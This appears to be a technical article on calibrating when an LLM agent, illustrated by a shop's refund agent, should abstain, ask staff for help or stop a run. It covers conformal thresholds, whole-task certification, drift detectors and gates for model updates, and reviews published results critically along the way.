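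Low accuracy alone makes useful abstention difficult. The small model is right on 19% of banking requests. For it to answer a tenth of them with a 10% error rate, 9 of every 19 correct answers would have to fall in its most confident tenth. Making the task easier can help more than changing the threshold. When Saeed and colleagues offered the small model five possible intents instead of 77, its accuracy rose to 81%. Before the agent chooses, the refund shop could similarly remove decisions that its policy rules out.

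A threshold that works on average can also fail for one kind of request. In one of Khosravi and Huo's tests, with a 40% limit, CSA released 88% of the answers to the easiest mathematics problems and 6% of the answers to the hardest. Of the released answers to the hardest problems, 49% were wrong, so the same threshold would have broken the limit if all the problems had been that hard.

In Saeed and colleagues' extreme case, the list of options omitted the correct one, so every answer was wrong. Using the learned score, the small model abstained on only 36% of these items and the larger one on only 17%. The researchers suggest that such cases may need a separate "none of the above" mechanism. For the refund agent, that could be a fifth decision, used when a request isn't about a refund.

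## Controlling errors over a whole task

The refund agent makes up to 20 choices per request, such as which order to open and what to ask the customer. A threshold certified for single decisions doesn't limit the chance that at least one of these choices is wrong. To limit that chance, the shop can split the allowed error rate across the steps or calibrate on whole tasks. Either way, the agent builds a conformal prediction set of possible actions at each step, acts if the set contains one action, and otherwise asks for help.

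### Dividing the allowance over the steps

The shop can keep the chance of any miss in 20 steps at or below 10% by allowing each step at most a 0.5% chance of a miss. The chance that at least one step misses is never more than the sum of the chances for each step, so the 10% limit holds however the steps depend on each other.

This takes a lot of data. With n calibration cases, the threshold for a step is the ⌈(n + 1) × 0.995⌉-th smallest score, which exists only if n is at least 199. With exactly 199 cases, the threshold is the largest score, so one odd case can determine it. With the shop's 99 cases, every threshold would be infinite and the agent would ask at every step. Step 20 also needs its own 199 cases, although many requests end before reaching it.

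Strict thresholds make the sets larger, so the agent asks more often. If it had an independent 10% chance of asking at each step, 88% of 20-step requests would include at least one question. The thresholds may be stricter than necessary, depending on how misses at different steps are related. If misses are independent, 9.5% of requests contain at least one, which is close to the limit. If misses occur in the same requests at every step, only 0.5% of requests contain any, and the shop has been 20 times stricter than necessary.

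### Treating the whole task as one case

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) calibrates on whole tasks instead. Its method, KnowNo, is for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language.

1. At each step, a language model proposes four actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each of the five a probability.
2. For each calibration task, find the step where the correct action got the lowest probability. The task's score is 1 minus that probability.
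3. Take the conformal threshold from these task scores in the usual way.
4. In deployment, apply the same threshold at every step. If one action remains, take it. Otherwise, ask a person to choose among those that remain.

Suppose the correct actions in one logged refund request had probabilities of 0.97, 0.62 and 0.91. The request's score is one minus the lowest probability, or 0.38. If the 90th smallest of 99 such scores is 0.70, the agent's set at each step includes every action with a probability of at least 0.30. The sets contain all of a task's correct actions exactly when the least likely correct action meets this threshold, which happens in at least 90% of tasks on average.

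The method assumes only that whole tasks are exchangeable, so the steps inside a task can depend on each other in any way. At a 10% error rate, it again needs only nine cases for a finite threshold, instead of 199 for each step. The steps don't have to share the error allowance equally, so steps where the agent is nearly always sure use very little of it. In *TRACE*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) also calibrate on whole tasks to decide how many tool descriptions an agent can drop from memory.

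Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which it had been given. With a target success rate of 75%, its plan was right in 76% of 50 trials, compared with 41% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total, needed help at 72% of steps to reach the same success rate.

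### How asking for help changes later steps

KnowNo calibrates each step on histories in which all earlier actions were correct. Histories in deployment also meet this condition until a prediction set omits the correct action. Up to that point, the agent takes the correct action if it is the only one in the set, and otherwise a person picks it. Once a set omits the correct action, the task counts as a failure, so later steps don't affect the guarantee.

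This argument holds only if the person chooses correctly every time. If the person chooses wrongly 2% of the time and the agent asks 12 times per request, about 22% of requests will include a wrong choice, which is more than twice the 10% allowance.

Asking a question must also not change the rest of the task. A customer who gets a question may leave or send a long reply, and the calibration runs contain no such histories. The shop could record new runs in which the agent asks questions, but how often it asks depends on the threshold, which depends on those runs. The shop can avoid this circular dependence for questions to staff by writing the chosen action into the history in the same form whether or not anyone was asked, but it can't do this for questions to customers.

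Even when the error allowance is divided among steps, the 0.5% limit at step 12 still has to hold for the histories that the deployed agent produces, including the help it has received by then.

### Certifying steps that are already calibrated

Whole-task calibration needs the scores from every step on the same tasks. A company that buys its steps from different vendors may have only a log of which steps missed. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) works out what the company can prove from such a log. The agent in Li's tests sorts network traffic into categories and then identifies the variant of an attack, with a 5% error allowance for each step.

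If the first step misses in a share p₁ of runs, the second in a share p₂, and both in a share q, the risk for the whole run is p₁ + p₂ − q. Equal division ignores q. Li describes the dependence between steps by the correlation of their misses, but bases the certificate on q because exact confidence bounds can be computed for a share. The certificate adds upper bounds on p₁ and p₂ and subtracts a lower bound on q. If the log covers both steps on the same runs, it is simpler to put a single upper bound on the share of runs in which either step missed.

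| Certificate | Average bound on the risk | Reduction from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 10.0% | |
| Separate bounds on p₁, p₂ and q | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| One bound on a miss at either step | 8.6% | 13.7% |

Dependence explains less than half of the room for improvement. Across six open models and two datasets, the measured risk averaged 7.3%, which is 2.7 points below the 10% limit. The two miss rates added up to 8.4%, so about 1.6 of those points came from steps that missed less often than they were allowed to, and 1.1 from misses that overlapped. A separate advantage of the audited bounds is that they apply to the pipelines actually deployed, with 95% confidence, whereas the 10% from equal division is an average over possible calibration sets.

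The correlation averaged 0.58 on one dataset and 0.01 on the other. On the first dataset, it was about as high when the two steps used different models as when they used the same one, and it disappeared when Li shuffled the runs. Some inputs were evidently hard at both steps for any model, so buying the second step from another vendor wouldn't make a shop's errors more independent. In an earlier version of the test, the correlation averaged 0.78, largely because the second label was just the first one renamed.

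Certification failed when the audits were small. With 397 and 109 runs on the two datasets, the single bound averaged 12.4%, worse than equal division. The improvement in the table required audits of 3,500 and 1,376 runs. If both steps miss in a fraction q of runs, an audit needs about 3/q runs to have a 95% chance of proving that any overlap exists, or 3,000 runs if q is one in 1,000. Even with the larger audits, the bound didn't get below 10% for 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. All five were on the dataset with almost no correlation, where the measured risk was close to 10%.

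With three or more steps, subtracting the overlap of every pair of steps can make the total risk look too low. If three steps all miss on the same 5% of runs, their miss rates add up to 15% and so do the three overlaps, so the result is zero, although the true risk is 5%. Li's valid version subtracts only enough overlaps to link all the steps without forming a loop. In this example it subtracts two, which gives 5%. The total risk can still vary widely for the same miss rates and pairwise overlaps. Li constructs two three-step cases in which every step has a 50% miss rate and every pair has a 27% overlap, but the total risks are 73% and 96%. The experiments cover only two steps.

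None of these certificates holds under a large shift. Li calibrated the first step on one dataset and used it on the other, in both directions and with all six models. The sets missed the correct category on all 2,000 inputs in each of the 12 tests, even though two of the models still ranked it first 77–78% of the time in one direction. Their confidence had dropped below what the old threshold required, so nearly all the sets were empty, which an operator could see without any labels.

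### Accepting or rejecting a run under drift

Many agents don't choose from a fixed list of actions at each step, so they can't use prediction sets in this way. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) instead calibrates a rule that accepts a run or hands it over. Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, such as one from checking whether a retrieved document supports the answer. The run's score is 1 minus the product of (1 − score) over its steps, so step scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02 give 0.16. This formula treats the steps as independent, but the guarantee doesn't require them to be, because the threshold is set using the outcomes of complete runs. The method picks the highest threshold at which (accepted failures + 1) / (calibration runs + 1) is at most α.

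If runs are exchangeable, at most a share α of all runs are both accepted and wrong, on average. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on selective risk, because every run the agent hands over counts as a success. The difference is large in the paper's most realistic test, in which an agent retrieved passages and sometimes called a counting tool. Retrieval became harder halfway through, and the target was 8%.

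| Rule | Accepted and wrong, after the change | Runs handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the final answer only | 35.5% | 56.4% |
| Scores of the prompt and retrieval only | 14.5% | |
| Whole run, fixed threshold | 22.9% | |
| ToolChain-CRC | 5.5% | 86.4% |

ToolChain-CRC met its target, but it accepted only 13.6% of runs, and about 40% of those (5.5/13.6) were wrong. A shop couldn't use an agent like that to handle refunds. The third row also undercuts the paper's main claim, that calibrating the whole run is what controls the risk. Whole-run calibration was usually enough in the simulations, but here, with a fixed threshold, it missed the target by a wide margin and did worse than scoring only the prompt and retrieval.

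To handle drift, ToolChain-CRC gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones and adds caution when few of them do. Its guarantee gains an error term, which is the distance between old and new runs multiplied by a constant that limits how fast risk can change with distance. This constant is unknown, so Opoku and Banahene estimate it from past runs. In a separate simulated test, the median margin for drift and sampling error was 0.675. A margin that large leaves the guarantee with almost no protective value, and the low error rate in that test came from handing over 97.7% of runs.

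The method also includes an alarm meant to stop a bad run early. Its false-alarm guarantee assumes that the alarm receives the actual losses, which usually require an audit after the run. The alarm is therefore better suited to monitoring a series of finished requests than to interrupting one. The test agent used deterministic tools instead of a language-model service, so it remains unclear whether the method works on agents like the shop's.

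### Why risk alone doesn't settle when to step in

All these rules act when a failure or a miss is likely enough. But if the refund agent opens the wrong file, it can close it again, whereas the shop can't easily get money back once the agent has sent it. Nor does a high risk of failure mean that help would prevent it. Lin and colleagues argue that the key question is whether acting differently now would change the outcome, and they call the relevant quantity the intervention advantage. For a history h, it is

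A(h) = E[utility if someone steps in now | h] − E[utility if the agent continues | h].

Stepping in is worthwhile when A(h) is positive. Suppose, as before, that a staff review costs $3, a wrong refund costs $30, and the review always finds the right decision. In both states below, 20% of requests will end in a wrong refund if nobody ever steps in.

| State | Cost of stepping in now | Expected cost of continuing | Intervention advantage |
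|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has opened an order that may be the wrong one | $3.00 | $1.65 | −$1.35 |
| The agent is about to send the money | $3.00 | $6.00 | +$3.00 |

In the second state, continuing has an expected cost of 0.20 × $30 = $6, so the shop should step in. In the first, it can wait and decide just before the payment, when the agent will know more. Suppose that by then a quarter of these requests will look doubtful, with a 68% risk, and the rest will have a 4% risk, which keeps the overall risk at 20%. If staff review only the doubtful ones, the expected cost is 0.25 × $3 + 0.75 × 0.04 × $30 = $1.65. A rule based on risk alone would treat the two states alike because both have a 20% risk.

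The advantage can also be negative when the risk is very high. For example, if a fake photograph would fool staff as often as it fools the agent, a review costs $3 without reducing errors.

The shop can't measure the intervention advantage directly from a log, because each request was either interrupted or left to continue. It could estimate the advantage by having staff step in at random on a small share of requests and comparing the costs with those of similar requests left alone. It should do this only at points where any mistake can still be undone.

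### Stopping a line of reasoning

The decision is simpler when quitting always has the same value. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen et al., 2026) studies this case for models that reason at length before answering. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and quitting earns a fixed reward r in between. After each token, the method estimates V, the probability that the final answer will be correct, and quits if V is below r. With r = 0.3, the model quits once its estimated chance of success falls below 30%.

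Davidov and colleagues prove that if V is exact, this rule earns at least as much on average as either always finishing or always quitting at once. It also does at least as well as checking V at one fixed point, if a model whose chance has fallen below r never recovers by that point. The rule is the best possible only under special conditions, including that no other model would do better by always finishing.

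Otherwise, the rule can quit too soon, because V doesn't account for the option to quit later. Suppose V is 0.28, and the next step will raise it to 0.90 with probability 0.2 or lower it to 0.125 with probability 0.8. With r = 0.3, the rule quits now and earns 0.30. Taking one more step and quitting only if V falls would earn 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.42 on average. The refund agent in the first state of the table above has the same reason to wait.

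In practice, a small network estimates V from the model's hidden states. Davidov and colleagues tested this approach on mathematics problems with two open models, setting r so that the models quit on 90% of problems. On the hard OlympiadBench problems, Phi-3 was right on 64% of those it answered, compared with 34% for the baseline methods and 16% when it answered everything. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 91%, 75% and 43%. But Phi-3 gave only about 6 correct answers per 100 problems, compared with 16 when it never quit.

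The proofs don't cover errors in the estimate of V. The tests of mid-task forecasts showed that such estimates can be far off, and a shift can make them worse. The fixed reward r also doesn't suit an agent whose actions have lasting effects, since quitting halfway through a refund is worth less than quitting before starting it.

### Betting that a run will fail

A single low forecast is weak evidence, so *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accumulates evidence over many steps. It first learns a monitor from finished runs. The monitor combines simple conditions, such as "the tool returned an error" and "the agent repeated an earlier action", and at each step it either fires or does not fire. It is meant to fire at most of the steps in failing runs and at fewer steps in successful ones.

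The method then bets against the run, much as Conformal Selective Acting bets on a threshold. It starts with a sum of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

- e^λ / (1 − p + p e^λ) if the monitor fires
- 1 / (1 − p + p e^λ) if it stays silent.

Here p is a reference firing rate between those of successful and failing runs, and λ is the size of the bet. The agent stops when the sum reaches 1/α. In the experiment, p was 0.78, λ was 0.328 and α was 0.01, so the sum grew by 6.5% when the monitor fired and shrank by 23% when it didn't. Reaching the threshold of 100 took 73 firings in a row, and each step without a firing cancelled about four firings.

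If the monitor's average chance of firing stays at or below p throughout all but a share ε of successful runs, the method stops at most a share α + ε of successful runs. The method learns p and the monitor from the same runs, so Chen and colleagues add terms to this bound for sampling error and for how much the monitor would change if one run were left out. They also assume that past and future successful runs are exchangeable, and that past and future failing runs are too. The guarantee therefore still holds if the overall success rate changes, but not if a new tool makes successful runs look different.

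The method was tested on a coding agent built on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, with 180 tasks for learning and 120 for evaluation. The method stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, which saved 34% of the tokens. The success rate was 18.3% across all runs without stopping and 21.6% among the runs that the method allowed to continue. The agent solved 19 tasks instead of 22, but used about 24% fewer tokens per solved task.

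The observed share of successful runs stopped by mistake is 14%, but with so few successful runs, the 95% interval is about 3% to 35%. The theorem doesn't narrow this range, because only 34 of the training runs succeeded. Even if leaving out a run never changed the monitor, the paper's simplified bound would only limit the share of successful runs stopped to about 34%, at 90% confidence.

The settings also suit only long runs. Over the refund agent's 20 steps, the sum could grow to at most 3.6, so the agent would never stop. A short task needs a monitor that rarely fires when things go well. With p = 0.1 and the bet size that the paper's formula gives for 20 steps, five firings in a row would be enough to stop the agent.

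## Detecting drift and recalibrating

A certified threshold protects the refund shop only while the requests, the policy and the model stay as they were when staff labelled the cases used to certify it. So the shop has to notice when any of them changes. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats this as statistical process control, the method factories use to monitor production lines. The operator picks a score for each completed interaction, learns its normal range, and raises an alarm when the score persistently falls outside that range.

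Some signals are available immediately and others weeks later.

| Signal | When available | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the request | At once | New kinds of request |
| Confidence | At once | Requests the model finds harder |
| Mix of predicted decisions | At once | A change in how often each decision is correct |
| Replies to fixed test prompts | Whenever the shop sends them | A changed model |
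| Correct decisions | Days or weeks later | More errors, whatever the cause |

### Four detectors

**Input embeddings.** Saeed and colleagues convert each input to an embedding and measure its distance from its nearest neighbours among 400 ordinary inputs. A question about phone contracts would lie far from everything in the refund log. This detector misses any change that leaves the requests looking the same, such as a shorter return window.

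One unusual request is weak evidence of drift, so the cumulative-sum method (CUSUM) adds up small deviations across requests. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which confidence on the latest request falls below its normal average. After each request, the running sum S is updated to max(0, S + z − 0.5). If average confidence drops by one standard deviation, S grows by about 0.5 per request and reaches an alarm level of 10 after about 20 requests. If the drop is less than half a standard deviation, S tends to fall back to zero, so the method can miss it. It also misses errors the model makes with its usual confidence. Saeed and colleagues apply the same sum to embedding distances.

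**A χ² test on predicted answers.** Suppose the agent normally chooses a full refund 40% of the time and each of the other three decisions 20% of the time. In 50 requests, the expected counts are 20, 10, 10 and 10. If the actual counts are 12, 8 and 8, with 22 refusals, the χ² statistic, which is the sum of (actual − expected)²/expected, is 18.4. It averages 3 when nothing has changed. If refusals rose only from 20% to 30%, it would average about 6, which is easy to mistake for chance. The test misses changes that don't alter the mix of predictions. For example, an agent that doesn't know about the shorter return window will keep granting the same share of refunds.

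**A martingale test of exchangeability** ranks each new conformal score among the earlier ones. The p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The test bets against exchangeability, much as Conformal Selective Acting bets on a threshold. For example, it can multiply its sum by 1.5 − p, so that a p-value of 0.05 raises the sum by 45% and one of 0.95 lowers it by 45%. If the alarm sounds when the sum has grown 100-fold, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, again by Ville's inequality. The test has to wait for outcomes if the scores depend on the correct decisions, but it can't detect a changed policy if they depend only on inputs.

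In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used simulations to show when martingale tests miss harmful shifts. When a shift was present from the first case, the test did not detect it because there were no normal cases for comparison. When the shift came after 100 normal cases, the test detected it in only a small fraction of runs. The test also had little power against slow drift, and its evidence of a shift can shrink again once most of the cases it compares come from the new conditions. Adding a large set of old calibration cases before the first deployment case helps when the shift is present from the start.

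### What the detectors caught

Saeed and colleagues tested the first three detectors on streams of 200 ordinary inputs followed by 200 inputs from a shifted set. The table shows the share of streams in which each detector raised an alarm, first for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and then for the 4-billion one.

| Detector | New domains | Requests that fit no category | Changed class frequencies | Altered option lists | False alarms |
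|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM of confidence | 98% / 97% | 98% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 34% / 8% | 2% / 5% |
| CUSUM of embedding distance | 97% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 6% / 5% |
| χ² test on predictions | 97% / 94% | 94% / 98% | 95% / 99% | 70% / 64% | 6% / 10% |

Only the χ² test detected the changed class frequencies, a form of label shift. The other two missed the change because each input still looked ordinary and the model's confidence had not changed. The χ² test needed about 36 inputs to detect it. These shifts were large, with some classes up to 10 or 100 times as common as others. When only half of the later inputs came from the shifted set, the detection rate fell to 80% and 86%.

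To limit false alarms, Saeed and colleagues simulated 200 streams without a shift, recorded each detector's highest value in each stream, and set the alarm level so that at most 5% of streams exceeded it. On 50 fresh streams, the χ² test raised three false alarms with the small model and five with the larger. Five or more would occur about one time in ten even if the true rate were 5%. But several other detectors also exceeded 5%, and Saeed and colleagues conclude that their setting was somewhat optimistic. The 5% applies to one stream of a few hundred inputs, so a shop that handles that many requests a day and restarts the detector each morning should expect a false alarm about every 20 days.

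Detecting drift inside a single conversation is much harder. In dialogues studied in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the detectors that met a 5% false-alarm target caught at most 11% of drifts within 33 turns. One detector with a fixed baseline couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, twice the length of the refund agent's longest task. The shop should therefore run its detectors across requests rather than within one.

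### Shift without harm, and harm without a visible shift

These detectors can raise an alarm even when errors haven't increased. After the 100-to-1 change in class frequencies, a threshold certified for a 10% error limit still had an average selective risk of 7.1% on the small model and 8.6% on the larger one. The size of a visible change also doesn't predict how much harm it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits and found that the only change that consistently hurt their classifier was moving the digit, which a person would hardly notice.

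Calibration can also degrade while the inputs stay the same. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned language models on one task after another and kept the original conformal thresholds. On Llama-3 8B, coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Across five models and seven task sequences, coverage fell about 3.4 times as much as accuracy. A team that monitored only inputs and accuracy would have missed most of the loss in coverage.

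The paper's largest single drop in coverage is weaker evidence. After a small Pythia model was trained on an unrelated sentiment task, its coverage on MNLI, a test with three possible answers, fell from 0.87 to 0.34 with little change in accuracy. But the model had been right only 30% of the time before this training, no better than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

### Testing for harm directly

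Podkopaev and Ramdas propose an alarm that sounds only when errors have risen by more than the operator tolerates.

1. From old labelled cases, compute an upper bound on the normal error rate. With 100 errors in 1,000 cases, this is about 12%.
2. Add a tolerance, such as 5 points, to get a limit of 17%.
3. As correct decisions arrive, compute a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment began. It has to be an anytime bound.
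4. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the limit.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error allowances for the two bounds. This holds for any pattern of drift, as long as the cases are independent. The same test works for the Brier score or the miss rate of prediction sets. In an experiment on images with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently lowered coverage by more than the tolerated 5 percentage points.

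A long period of good performance delays the alarm. If the agent errs on 10% of its first 2,000 requests and 25% of later ones, its overall error rate takes another 1,750 requests to reach 17%. To reduce this delay, the monitor can start a new test at every request and raise an alarm when any test does. A false alarm is then certain eventually, but if each test has at most a 0.001 probability of raising one, false alarms come at least 1,000 requests apart on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives another method, whose expected delay is shorter when the shift raises the average loss more.

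Labelling cases takes most of the time in monitoring. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed by having a second model judge the unlabelled cases and using a few true labels to correct its bias. Suppose the second model marks 12% of 1,500 unchecked refund decisions as wrong. On 100 decisions that staff also checked, it marks 11% as wrong and staff find that 16% are. The estimated error rate is 12% + (16% − 11%) = 17%. The false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the second model is, but a bad one saves little time.

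Adding unlabelled cases sped up detection modestly in a test of a question-answering model, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step. The true risk passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using the labelled cases alone. It came at about step 450 when GPT-4.1 was the judge and the reliance on its verdicts could be adjusted.

### Separating shifts that reweighting can absorb

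If the shop already reweights its calibration cases, a new mix of requests doesn't need to trigger an alarm as long as the weights correct for it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests this with two martingales. The first uses only inputs, and when it detects a change, the method starts estimating weights for covariate shift. The second uses correct outcomes and computes its p-values with those weights. If the weights account for the change, the p-values stay evenly spread and the second martingale doesn't grow.

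| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A covariate shift that the weights absorb |
| Alarm | Alarm | A covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| No alarm | Alarm | A changed relation between inputs and correct answers |

For an agent, a silent model update can also produce the pattern in the last row, because it changes the scores without changing the requests. The shop should therefore check the model before blaming the policy. The middle row is also ambiguous, because the mix of requests and the policy can change together.

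Prinster and colleagues shifted medical-spending data toward easier cases, so ordinary prediction intervals covered more than the intended 90%. The unweighted martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted one adapted and narrowed the intervals. After harmful changes in three data sets, WATCH took 116 to 190 cases on average to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Much of this advantage disappeared when both used versions designed for repeated alarms, with delays differing by fewer than ten cases on two of the three data sets.

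These experiments used small neural networks on tables and images, not language-model agents. The theory also requires that the next case not depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases they were. An agent that learns from each request in turn can violate this condition. The first four versions of the paper omitted it, but Prinster and colleagues say the correction doesn't affect their experiments, where the condition holds automatically under the hypothesis they test.

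### What to do after an alarm

The cheapest and most reversible responses should come first.

1. Raise the confidence threshold or send more requests to staff.
2. Label a random sample of cases that arrived after the change.
3. Certify a threshold on that sample.
4. Update the model only if the certified threshold leaves too much work for staff.

Saeed and colleagues tested the first step by switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm. On exam questions, the share of streams that exceeded a 10% error limit after the change fell from 98% to 44% with the small model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one. On requests that fit no category, that share rose from 20% to 38% with the small model. The stricter threshold cut the answer rate from 14% to 5% without making the remaining answers safer. Extra caution therefore allows time to collect fresh labels but can't replace them. Xie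 notes that old guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt after a break.

For the second and third steps, suppose the shop wants 90% confidence that the stricter threshold keeps selective risk below 10%. It decides in advance to label 200 decisions that the agent would make at that threshold, including any that staff have taken over. By the Clopper–Pearson bound used earlier, the threshold passes if at most 14 of these decisions are wrong.

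| Fresh labels | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 62% |
| 200 | 14 | 92% |

With a true error rate of 8%, the threshold would pass only 36% of the time, even with 200 labels. If the agent drafts 50 such decisions a day, collecting the sample takes four days. The shop can't stop early just because the first 100 look good, unless it uses a betting method designed for early stopping. If conditions are still drifting, the sample reflects average conditions over those four days rather than conditions on the fifth.

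### A gate for model updates

When labelled cases from new conditions arrive, Saeed and colleagues train an updated model on those cases and some old ones. They deploy it only if it beats the current model on 80 new cases kept out of training and its accuracy on old cases falls by no more than 5 points.

The first is a sign test that counts only the cases that exactly one model gets right. Suppose the update corrects 12 errors and introduces 5. An update no better than the old model would do at least this well 7% of the time. This is under the 10% limit, so the update passes. With 10 corrections and 6 new errors, that probability is 23% and the update fails, even though it gained 5 points on these cases. The method tests both a half-trained and a fully trained version, so the chance of accepting a useless update can reach 20%.

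Each round used 560 labelled cases: 300 for training, 80 for the gate that accepts or rejects an update, 160 for certifying a new threshold and 20 for checking later updates. On banking requests, the small model's update failed the gate when trained on 75 cases. An update trained on 150 cases passed and raised accuracy from 18% to 40%.

After four rounds, the small model averaged 70.5% accuracy across old and new conditions, compared with 66.3–68.1% for five other training methods. Most of the gain came from how Saeed and colleagues trained the model, since removing the gate lowered the average by only 1.2 points. The gate helped most clearly in a control round where nothing had changed, when it rejected the update in every run. With the larger model, it also rejected useful updates on financial topics in all three runs, because gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points were too small to confirm on 80 cases.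 The larger model finished 0.4 to 1.4 points below the other methods.

The new thresholds were less reliable than the updates. On financial topics, they let the small model answer about 1% of inputs, and 40% of its answers were wrong. They let the larger model answer about 7%, and 27% of its answers were wrong. These error rates come from only about 5 and 22 answers, respectively. On the original tasks, the small model's selective risk was 11.6%, above the 10% limit. Saeed and colleagues recommend larger samples for both the gate and certification.

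### Recalibrating after an update

The gate measures accuracy, so it can accept an update that lowers coverage. Methods that preserve accuracy don't prevent this either. When Shihab and colleagues mixed old training cases into each round for Llama-3 8B, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but coverage fell by 22.8.

Rescoring stored cases to reset the threshold, the simple repair for a replaced model, also works here. Shihab and colleagues held out 200 labelled cases per task from training and reset each task's threshold separately after every update, which cut the average coverage loss from 20.6 points to 1.5. The table compares several repairs for Llama-3 8B after a varied sequence of tasks.

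| Repair | Coverage loss in points |
|---|---|
| Keep the old thresholds | 33.1 |
| One threshold from the latest task | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold from all tasks together | 5.6 |
| A separate threshold for each task | 1.8 |

With 50 stored cases per task, separate thresholds left a coverage loss of 4.8 points, and with 1,000 the loss was 0.6. These losses are close to the chance variation in coverage between calibration sets of those sizes, so they don't suggest that the updates did lasting damage to the models' usefulness for conformal prediction.

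A vendor's update needs the same treatment, but the shop may not know it has happened. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that a hosted model can change without a new version name or address. It proposes automatic checks that block an update until it meets set standards, which works only if the vendor lets customers postpone the change. Otherwise the shop has to detect the change itself. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies how to do this with few queries by comparing a model's replies at two times. The shop could also rerun its stored cases every week and compare the new scores with the old, which would reveal a changed model and supply the new threshold.

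After a drift alarm, the few new labels are the team's most useful training data, but if the team trains on all of them, it has none left to calibrate the updated agent.
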